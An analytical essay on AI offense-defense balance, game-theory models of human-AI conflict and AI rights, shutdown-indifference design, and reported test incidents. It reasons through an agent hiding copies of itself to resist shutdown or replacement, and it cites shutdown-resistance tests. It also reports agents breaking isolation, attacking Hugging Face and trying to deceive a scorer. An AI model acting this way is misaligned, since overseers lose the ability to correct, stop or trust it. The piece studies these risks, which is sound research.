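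*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favors offense because an attacker needs only a single flaw that the defender overlooked. At *x* = 0.99, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 flaws is open. That chance falls to about 10% only when both sides reach *x* = 0.999. An agent that cares only about its archive might well keep going until then.

Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted in War on the Rocks that defenders would eventually find every flaw there was to find, provided they found flaws faster than new ones appeared. If ten new flaws appear each month and each takes a month to find and repair, about ten are open at any time, however long the defender has been working. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system in which new flaws keep appearing and attackers attract more attackers. In the model, a well-balanced defense can withstand faster recruitment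 of attackers than a poorly balanced one before the number of exploits grows without limit.

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that a defender will eventually block a finite set of attacks if it always has some chance of discovering each one, its repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If the set keeps growing, the defender may eventually block each attack without ever being safe from all of them at once.

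A bounded goal makes it easier for an agent to fix the flaws in its software. A finished weather archive needs few new features, so its agent can leave the software almost unchanged and work through a list of flaws that hardly grows. A company that ships new products every week can't do that, and neither can an agent that keeps adding defensive systems, because each system brings its own flaws.

Two AIs may also discover the same flaws. In an appendix, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this overlap favors the defender. If both agents searched with the same model and found the same 50 flaws, the number open to attack would be zero instead of 25, as long as the defender repaired them first.

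### Attackers and defenders in 2025 and 2026

Evidence on which side AI helps more is recent and mixed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. But when defenders also had to keep their services running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests could easily be too few to detect a real advantage for either side.

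*ExploitGym* (2026) tests only attack, by giving AI agents known flaws to turn into working exploits. With standard defenses switched off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the defenses on cut success substantially but didn't eliminate it, so an archive agent would not want to rely on them alone.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) instead studies real software, using Project Glasswing, which gave participating firms access to frontier AI for finding flaws. The analysis pairs each flaw with a firm and adjusts for the firm, month of publication, type of weakness and severity. It compares whether attackers exploited the flaw within one or three months, and whether it was a zero-day, meaning here that attackers were using it before its disclosure.

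Attackers weren't using the extra flaws that AI uncovered, and the number of zero-days did not change. The share of flaws that were zero-days could easily mislead. If 10 of 100 disclosed flaws are zero-days and AI adds 100 that nobody was attacking, the share falls from 10% to 5%, but attackers still exploit the same 10. The unchanged number of zero-days is roughly what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts at low levels of investment, where a repair rarely closes a flaw that the attacker knows about. It could also mean that the benefits take longer to appear.

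Defenders must also fix a flaw after finding it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses five software environments to test whether new attacks succeed after a defender has stopped the original exploit, which can't be learned from counting patches. Even a good patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Business Standard's *AI-powered cyberattacks are rising* cites a finding by the security company Qualys that attackers began exploiting 46 of 52 flaws before organizations had finished installing the updates. Qualys sells security products, and flaws that attract attention may be unusually dangerous, so the figure probably doesn't describe flaws in general.

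Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) holds that AI can ultimately be a net positive for security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. But in September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported his warning and added that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, though nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

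An archive agent might escape some of these difficulties because it controls its own server and can install a patch within minutes, but its town council probably can't act that quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses organizations like the council, which run custom software and adopt new defenses late. Cheap AI labor also makes it worthwhile to attack small, unusual systems that human hackers used to ignore, such as a municipal weather archive.

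### Whether the balance can be measured

Some political scientists doubt that technology determines the balance between attack and defense at all. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Keir Lieber, 2000) examined railways, late-nineteenth-century artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and found little evidence that changes in the technological balance explain when states go to war. *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (Stephen Biddle, 2001) argued that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. In March 1918, for instance, German troops used largely familiar weapons and much better tactics to break through the kind of trench lines that had held for more than three years.

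Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann had defended the concept against earlier versions of these objections in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. They assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so poor tactics count as a lack of skill and don't change the balance. Analysts can then estimate the balance with the methods they already use to predict how a military campaign would go.

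This makes the balance measurable in principle, but it is harder to apply to AIs, because nobody knows yet what the best use of a million servers would be, and a software update could improve an agent's tactics overnight. Even a perfect measurement would hold only at one level of investment, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean the temptation to attack, the cost of defense, the amount of damage and several other things. It concludes that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, since the goal is to help defense either way. That is sensible advice for a government, but an agent that has to decide whether its neighbor's servers are dangerous still needs an estimate of the balance.

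An argument from 2026 applies the idea to order among many powerful parties. If attackers always had the advantage, everyone would do best to strike first, and only a ruler could keep the peace. But equals can live together without a ruler if attackers stand to lose more than they gain, and defenders can help make that so. An intruder has to stay hidden through the whole attack, since a defender needs to notice it only once. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker has a 65% chance of being caught. A greedy agent hoping to capture 20 servers would then do better to leave its neighbors alone if it would lose 11 servers when caught.

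Critics reply that this assumes the victims survive the attack, can punish the attacker, and can watch everywhere it might keep its machines. A superintelligence might get around all of these conditions, for instance by building factories underground or in space. Weaker agents that attack out of fear pose another problem. An archive agent barely cares about losing 11 spare servers, so its neighbors can deter it only by making an attack more dangerous to the archive than waiting.

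## Humans who can shut an AI down

The town council that set up the weather archive can turn off the agent looking after it without breaking in. It can also retrain the agent, or delete it and install a newer model. The council would see these as ordinary safeguards, but any of them could leave the files untended. The agent therefore has a reason to take precautions against the council. Some AI models have already resisted shutdown in tests.

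If the agent hides a dormant copy of itself on a server in another country, the copy doesn't threaten another AI's archive, but the council can no longer rely on being able to turn the agent off if it goes wrong. So the passive defenses that are safest between AIs can still endanger humans. If the council finds the hidden copy, it will probably tighten its controls, which will give the agent more reason to hide the next one.

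### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this mutual threat as a game between humans and AIs. Each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack could be shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Either attacker would try to disempower the other side permanently, since an opponent that recovered could strike back. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

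| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whether humans ignore it or attack it. If they ignore it, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, a gain of 2,000 (greed). If they attack, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing (fear). Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance alone can't solve it, because each side gains by attacking even if it is sure the other won't.

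Salib and Goldstein say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters. They assume that a successful attacker gains resources the victim would have used, that attacks destroy some of what is at stake, that attacking is better than being caught undefended, and that two attacks destroy more than one does. They acknowledge that the real situation could be a Stag Hunt instead, and say they modeled it as a Prisoner's Dilemma partly because that is the hardest case to solve.

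The game applies only to AIs that have goals conflicting with human goals, can predict what others will do and plan around it, and are moderately powerful. Salib and Goldstein count an AI as moderately powerful if humans can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of defeating them. The game excludes weaker AIs because they would have no hope of winning, and much stronger ones because they might have nothing to fear.

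Under current law an AI is its owner's property, which makes an attack more likely. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than one that shares 80%, so the owner has a reason to replace it even if it has done no harm. If the AI resisted, the police and perhaps the army would help the owner, so the AI may have to treat all of humanity as its opponent. The owner gets most of the benefit from shutting the AI down, but everyone shares the danger of its response.

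### An AI that needs very little

The payoffs are for an AI that can use everything it captures, which the archive agent can't. Suppose a peaceful world contains 6,000 units, as in the table, and the archive needs 10 of them. Humans then have 5,990 in peace and only 5,000 after a successful attack, so they would attack only out of fear. If their other payoffs stay the same, they do better to leave the agent alone as long as they think it is more than about 50% likely to leave them alone.

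The agent cares only about the archive's chance of surviving. If fighting humans is as risky for the archive as fighting another AI was in the earlier contest (a 50% chance of survival when both sides attack), the agent again has to be about 91% sure that humans will leave it alone before it chooses not to attack. The game has become a Stag Hunt, in which the main obstacle to peace is the agent's fear that humans will attack.

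Humans can reduce this fear without giving up the power to shut the agent down. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown as an attack because an AI that is off can't pursue its goal, but someone else can look after an archive. If the council could show that the files would have a 60% chance of surviving without the agent, the agent would have no reason to attack even if it expected a shutdown, because fighting would give the files only a 50% chance.

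However, the owner may want the AI's labor as well as its server. Much cheaper software could do the job of an advanced AI that spent all day watching weather records. If the AI's other possible work were worth more than 990 units to humans, they would again prefer to attack. The agent could avoid this by willingly doing other work, and it would give up very little by doing so once the archive is complete. Humans also have to find out that its goal is bounded, and its hidden copies would make that harder to believe.

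### A deal that both sides prefer to war

The two sides could also bargain instead of attacking or ignoring each other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model that James Fearon developed in 1995, in which two sides have to divide a pot of resources. War gives each side a chance of winning everything but destroys part of the pot. The sides could have shared that part, so there is always some deal that both prefer to fighting.

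If the odds are even and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, if humans would win with probability *p* and war would destroy a fraction *d*, their share can be anything from

*p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Goldstein gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is what the AI expects from war, so the most humans can get is the remainder, 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

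Fearon's model treats the causes of war as reasons two sides might miss a deal that would leave both better off than fighting. For example, they might disagree about who would win. If fighting would destroy 20% of the pot and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of the pot by fighting, and no division can give both that much. A deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125%.

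Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree more than states do about who would win a war. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and AI test scores are a poor guide to who would win one. Either side might also bluff. He thinks many humans will assume that they can't lose, and so would insist on at least 0.8 of the pot. The AI would accept the remaining 0.2 only if it put its own chance of winning at 25% or less.

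This problem is much smaller if the AI has a bounded goal. An archive agent that needs 1% of the pot could give even very overconfident humans the other 99%. It wouldn't need to agree with them about who would win, but it would need to trust them not to take the last 1%.

If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. A side that escalates alone gets 0.3 and leaves the other with nothing, so each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint too. Human enemies have often kept to obvious limits, such as stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas, and have spared civilians partly to protect their own. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return. Goldstein suggests publishing a list that pairs each human city with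 a particular computing cluster, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. An AI agent's archive could serve the same purpose if the agent cared about it enough and couldn't secretly copy it.

### Preventive war

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war can still fight if those odds are about to change. In a preventive war, a side that expects to become relatively weaker attacks before its rival grows stronger. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and, according to some scholars, Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 out of fear of Russia. He expects AIs to grow more powerful, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power and perhaps as AIs improve themselves.

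To see how this can prevent a deal, imagine two rounds, each with a pot worth 1. A war in the first round destroys 20% of both pots, and the winner keeps the rest. Humans have a 90% chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 10% chance in the second.

| Option for humans | First pot | Second pot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Peace, if the AI bargains as hard as it can later | at most 1 | 0.08 | at most 1.08 |
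| Peace, if humans get the best later deal the AI would accept | at most 1 | 0.28 | at most 1.28 |

Humans therefore do better by attacking, even if the AI offers them the entire first pot. The AI expects only 0.16 from war now, so it would be willing to promise them more of the second pot. But nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger, which makes this a commitment problem.

A smaller change in power might not cause a war. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 60%, the AI could offer them the whole first pot, and they would expect at least 0.48 from the second. Peace would then be worth at least 1.48 to them, slightly more than war. Goldstein also cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining if power shifts continuously. This makes sudden jumps especially dangerous, and Goldstein recommends limiting how quickly AIs gain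 abilities and how far they can improve other AIs.

A bounded goal would help here too. If the AI needs only 1% of each pot, it has no use for power to take more, and humans can expect 1.98 from peace. But they don't know whether its goal is bounded. Suppose both a bounded AI and a greedy one would take only 1% of the first pot, but the greedy one would leave humans with only 0.08 in the second round. Humans should then wait only if they think the AI's goal is at least 41% likely to be bounded.

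Defensive accumulation raises this figure sharply. If an AI with a bounded goal would still take half of the second pot to protect its archive, humans would have to be about 88% sure that the goal was bounded. A guardian that wants to avoid a preventive war therefore has good reason to limit its defenses and to let humans check the limit while they are still strong enough to attack.

### Bargaining over the off switch

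Humans could also try to prevent the change in power by persuading the AI to accept an off switch, but the switch itself changes who has power. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage they can use to demand more later.

Suppose humans and an AI have even odds of winning a war and divide the pot equally, and the AI then accepts an off switch that raises the humans' chance of winning to 90%. The AI could then expect only 0.08 of the pot from a war, so humans could demand up to 0.92. They may have promised to keep dividing the pot equally, but the AI has given up the power that made the promise believable.

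A less reliable switch would create a smaller version of the same problem. If it raised the humans' chance to 70%, they could demand up to 0.76. Goldstein makes a similar point about an AI that wants the right to improve itself, except that in that case humans would have to worry about the next round of bargaining.

An archive agent might accept an off switch more easily if shutdown didn't endanger the archive. The council could give copies of the files to a library in another town and agree to check the copies before any planned shutdown. The agent would no longer be able to resist, but the council would gain nothing by destroying the records. The library would need working copies in advance, because in an emergency the council might have to press the switch without checking.

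### Rights to trade, own property and sue

Salib and Goldstein consider the most obvious legal reassurance, a right not to be shut down, and find it unreliable. In their example, humans respect the right but still make the AI work mostly for them, which gives the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting humans who are also attacking, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep more than 3,000, so they would do better to ignore the AI, which could then attack them. Humans might also repeal the right whenever it became burdensome.

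Both objections are weaker for an AI with a bounded goal. If 10 units are enough to keep the archive safe, humans could give up those units and still have 3,989. Humans would also gain much less by repealing the right later.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. The contracts they have in mind are ordinary deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power. They don't expect a contract to stop either side from attacking, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

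Without a court, the buyer in such a deal would be tempted to take the vaccine and not pay. Enforceable contracts remove the temptation, and in Salib and Goldstein's example each side then gains 3 units from every exchange. A successful attack brings 5,000 units once and ends all trade, so after 1,667 exchanges peace has paid more. The original game becomes this one:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
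|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

This is a Stag Hunt, so both sides might still attack out of fear that the other will. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could still exploit those AIs freely, so giving up that option would be a credible signal that they intend to trade.

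They leave out discounting, which they say would generally just require more exchanges. But no number of exchanges is enough if the chance that trade ends after each one is above 0.06%, because trade then earns less than 5,000 units on average. Humans and AIs might make billions of deals, so the risk per deal could be far smaller than this, but each deal might also be worth less. The two sides also must not know in advance which exchange will be the last. If they did, each would have a reason to attack just before it, and by the same reasoning before every earlier one.

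There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings support the general idea, but neither case involved a partner that might soon be able to manage without the other side.

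### If AIs stop needing humans

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if humans had nothing to offer, but they argue that humans could remain useful to AIs that are better at everything. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI searching for prime numbers might likewise pay humans to maintain its machines so that it can use its computing power for the search.

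This depends on what the AI is short of. Humans don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips could hire humans and pay them in something else. But if it were short of energy, it might prefer to take the energy that keeps humans alive. Salib and Goldstein also accept that a sufficiently powerful AI could lose almost nothing by attacking, and that AI rights would then make no difference.

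The search for primes never ends, whereas the archive agent finished its main job in a week. Its machines are mostly idle, so it gives up very little by maintaining them itself. It might need to buy only electricity and an occasional disk. Trade would therefore bring almost none of the large gains that are supposed to keep the peace, although the agent would also gain little from an attack.

The agent would benefit much more from legal protection, which could replace some of its own defenses. Salib and Goldstein treat property rights and the right to sue mainly as support for contracts, but for a guardian these may be the most important rights. An agent that always wanted more defenses could make good use of trade, but it would spend the proceeds on the defenses that worry its neighbors.

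### If rights pay for the build-up

Rights would let an AI earn money and buy servers openly. Salib and Goldstein think this would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful AI used its rights to become so strong that it no longer needed or feared humans. Even then, they argue, rights would probably only delay a conflict, because in their model, conflict is practically certain without rights.

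The argument depends heavily on that certainty. Suppose humans would lose 40% of conflicts with an AI that has no rights. Granting it rights cuts the chance of a conflict to 30%, but by the time one happens, the AI has become so strong that humans lose 90% of the time. The overall chance of defeat with rights is then 27%, compared with 40% if conflict without rights were certain. But if the chance of conflict without rights were only 50%, the chance of defeat without them would be 20%, so granting rights would increase the risk.

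Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. AIs couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to keep records of how they use computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Rights would also make it possible to punish AIs, since an AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway has nothing to lose by breaking the law.

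These duties need some adjustment for a guardian. A fine would hardly deter an agent with money it can't otherwise use, and a penalty that endangered the archive would give it a new reason to fear the law. A ban on weapons does little to restrict servers that can switch from defense to attack. A cap on how many servers the agent may own would be easier to check. The law could limit copies of the agent itself but let it make as many copies of its files as it liked, since those copies are its best passive defense.

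### If humanity isn't one player

A model that treats humanity as one player leaves out the companies, governments and individuals who might act separately. Salib and Goldstein reply that models of war often treat countries as single players too, and that laws help millions of people act together. They think treating AIs as one player may not be much of a simplification, because many copies of one system could share a goal and coordinate.

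But the simplification matters a lot for an AI that has to trust every human who can reach it. If 20 companies could each shut the archive agent down, and each independently had a 5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be 64%. Each company would have to be about 99.5% likely to leave the agent alone for the agent to be 91% sure that all 20 would. A legal right that binds every company could therefore be far more useful than a promise from any one of them.

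Having many humans involved could also make peace easier. If the agent's owner treated it badly, another company might offer it a better contract. Divided humans would also find it harder to organize an attack. So would divided AIs, and Goldstein suggests building them with different designs and ties to different countries so that they can't easily unite. However, with many separate parties, one frightened company or one aggressive AI might be enough to start a conflict that most of the others didn't want.

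Extended versions of the game replace humanity with a single AI laboratory or a national government. Another version keeps the original two players but supposes that an AI already helps run the economy by the time it becomes dangerous. An attack then destroys things that both sides use:

| Outcome | Moderate dependence | Deep dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,500 each | 4,000 each |
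| Only the AI attacks | AI 4,000, humans 0 | AI 3,000, humans 0 |
| Only humans attack | Humans 3,000, AI 0 | Humans 2,000, AI 0 |
| Both attack | 500 each | 500 each |

With moderate dependence, humans would prefer peace, but the AI still gains by attacking. Humans can predict this, so both sides attack. With deep dependence, peace becomes possible if humans think the AI is more than 20% likely to hold back and the AI thinks humans are more than 33% likely to do the same. These payoffs are guesses, but they show why AIs have to depend on humans as well as humans on AIs. A guardian that could run its archive alone might not depend on humans.

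### Designing an AI that doesn't mind being shut down

A different approach is to build an AI that has no reason to resist being shut down. Salib and Goldstein mention this only in passing, citing the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work on what he calls the shutdown problem. If the approach worked, the archive agent wouldn't need to trust the council, and the council would have less reason to strike first.

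A designer might score the agent only on whether the archive stayed intact while the agent was running. Shutdown would then no longer count as a failure. But the longer the agent ran, the more likely it would be to lose something, so an early shutdown would improve its expected score. It might even alarm the council on purpose to get itself shut down.

Another possibility is to give the agent a bonus when someone shuts it down, equal to what it expects to lose by being shut down. If the archive has a 99% chance of surviving with the agent and a 60% chance without it, the right bonus is 0.39. With a bonus of 0.3 the agent would still resist, and with 0.5 it would try to get itself shut down. The bonus would also have to change whenever the agent's expectations did. Even the right bonus would only make the agent indifferent to shutdown, so it would have no reason to keep the off switch working.

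Training an AI to be indifferent to shutdown may also be as hard as giving it the goals its developers want, which Salib and Goldstein argue developers can't do reliably. Indifference is at least a narrower aim, and developers can test for it by pressing the switch. But an AI that recognized the test might cooperate only until it had a real chance to resist.

An agent that really was indifferent to being shut down could still be a poor guard. A rival that wanted the archive's disk space could disable the agent by reaching its off switch or tricking the council into pressing it. The council would therefore have to protect the switch as carefully as the archive.

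## How language models have treated rivals in tests and incidents

Researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in charge of simulated countries, fisheries and food supplies. Many of these models built up weapons, attacked or took too much from a shared supply. It is much less clear whether any of them did so to protect something they already had.

An agent may gather resources, for example by collecting passwords or taking over servers, either to finish a task or for defense. If it gathers them only to finish the task, it has no reason to continue afterward, and a rival's presence should make little difference. Evidence of defensive accumulation would have to show that an agent kept gathering resources after it had succeeded because another agent might undo its success.

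### Simulated nations, a shared lake and scarce food

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight AI agents each lead an invented country for 14 turns. The agents could send messages and take actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. In each simulation, all eight ran on the same model, which was GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat or a version of GPT-4 without safety training. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

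"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested five language models in simulated wargames and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 took no violent action there, while the version without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time.

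Military capacity rose steadily for every model in every scenario, although the agents could have gained political stability by disarming. This is the result closest to defensive accumulation. Rivera and colleagues read it as a sign of an arms race, and they suspect that the models equate military spending with security. But in Richardson's equations, a nation's stock of arms can grow because it reacts to the other side (*k*) or because of a motive unrelated to the other side (*g*). Either could produce the same steady rise across the eight nations. The experiment never simulated a nation without others present, so it can't separate these explanations.

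The instructions may also have caused some of the conflict. They described some nations as wanting to change the world order and others as wanting to keep it, so even the neutral scenario mixed something like greedy agents with something like security seekers. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals. They also suggest that the models may have learned from writing on international relations, which covers how nations escalate more than how they de-escalate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, cites other evidence that models often respond more aggressively than people do in military simulations.

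*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language model agents would restrain their use of a shared resource. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the agents can catch 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If they each try to catch 12 tons, the lake is empty in the third month.

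Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents could keep a shared resource going for 12 months. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models tested, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs, and most of the models never succeeded. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way also helped.

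In another test, a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare joined four GPT-4o agents. The resource then lasted in only 5 of 15 runs. With so few runs, this drop could easily be chance, although the average catch also fell by almost half. The newcomer was greedy by design, but the other agents had no bounded goal to protect. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each agent's goal in this simulation is to maximize its consumption and survival.

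*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack one another. When energy was plentiful, the agents shared it and reproduced without being told to. When energy was extremely scarce, the larger models attacked more than 80% of the time, while the smaller models did not become aggressive.

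This fits Hirshleifer's condition that anarchy can last only if everyone has enough to survive. But an agent that robs its neighbor to avoid starving needs the energy immediately, so a clearer case of defensive accumulation would be a well-fed agent that hoarded energy in case its neighbor turned hostile.

### Crisis games with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could act differently. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

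Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Eight of the options involved giving something up, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Results between different models also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
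| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had no deadline, but it escalated sharply when it was about to lose permanently at a deadline. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the simulation made its actions more extreme than the ones it had chosen.

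Claude's play counts against Kydd's method of building trust through low-stakes meetings. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, its actions went beyond its announcements in 60–70% of cases. A rival that trusted Claude because of its early record would have badly misjudged it. Kydd's theory allows for such misjudgments when the early stakes are too small.

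Payne treats the models' refusal to concede as puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules may explain part of it, because every game ended with a winner and a concession could bring a player closer to losing. No player had a role like that of an archive agent, which could give up a great deal of territory without losing anything it wanted. Payne also describes the models' assessments of their rivals as unprompted, but the games required them to judge their opponent's intentions and credibility on every turn.

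*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests models on game-theory dilemmas. In one, a defense minister can either limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. The scenario has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so Grok's choice could reflect ordinary calculation as easily as fear.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* comes closer to changing only the rivals. In this 2026 experiment, agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. War often broke out early, even when the agents could send public messages. Telling the agents which round would be the last made war more likely, and playing with three agents instead of two raised its probability by 16.3 percentage points.

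That increase doesn't necessarily mean that a third agent made the others more afraid. If each agent independently had a one-in-three chance of attacking at some point, the chance of war would rise from 56% with two agents to 70% with three, even though no agent had become more aggressive. This rise of about 15 points is the largest that adding a third agent could produce if all the agents acted independently and were equally likely to attack, and it would account for nearly all of the measured effect. The game also gave agents no way to build defenses, so it couldn't show whether they would have accumulated any.

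### Shutdown and replacement

In the shutdown tests mentioned at the start, some agents took precautions that an archive agent might take. But an agent could also resist shutdown because it hasn't finished its work, and in these tests its operators, not a competing AI, might switch it off.

Tests of replacement by another model could be more informative, because the replacement is a kind of rival. Suppose the town council told the archive agent that a successor would take over tomorrow. If the agent cared only about the files, it would resist a careless successor but not one that would protect them equally well. An agent that resisted both would be protecting its own existence or role. Testers who offer only one kind of successor can't tell these motives apart.

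### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using tasks from ExploitGym to test how well the agents could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

Two employees of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack.

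Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon found another way to produce the correct answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check their methods. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped to find information about how it worked in Hugging Face's systems. METR believes that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could probably have passed with the answers they already had.

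Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR later concluded that understanding the scorer was the more important motive. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
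| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main motive for about 30. METR warns that it didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

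The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might have something useful, so none of this is evidence of defense against rivals. They had no finished achievement to protect, because they hadn't yet passed the test, and Hugging Face wasn't threatening to take anything from them. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials do fit Omohundro's argument that resources help with almost any goal. But the question about an archive agent is what it does after it succeeds, and the incident doesn't show whether a passing score would have satisfied these agents. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably before they could submit their work.

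The agents didn't put their own survival first, either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. Several of them had already concluded that they were unlikely to pass, so they may not have been giving up much.

The agents did take some small precautions to protect their means of finishing the task. They saved notes so their work would survive when their machines reset, and they began signing messages to prevent impersonation. They also put enormous effort into getting past a check that didn't exist. This resembles an archive agent's preparations for a hypothetical enemy, except that these agents imagined a danger to a result they were still trying to get.

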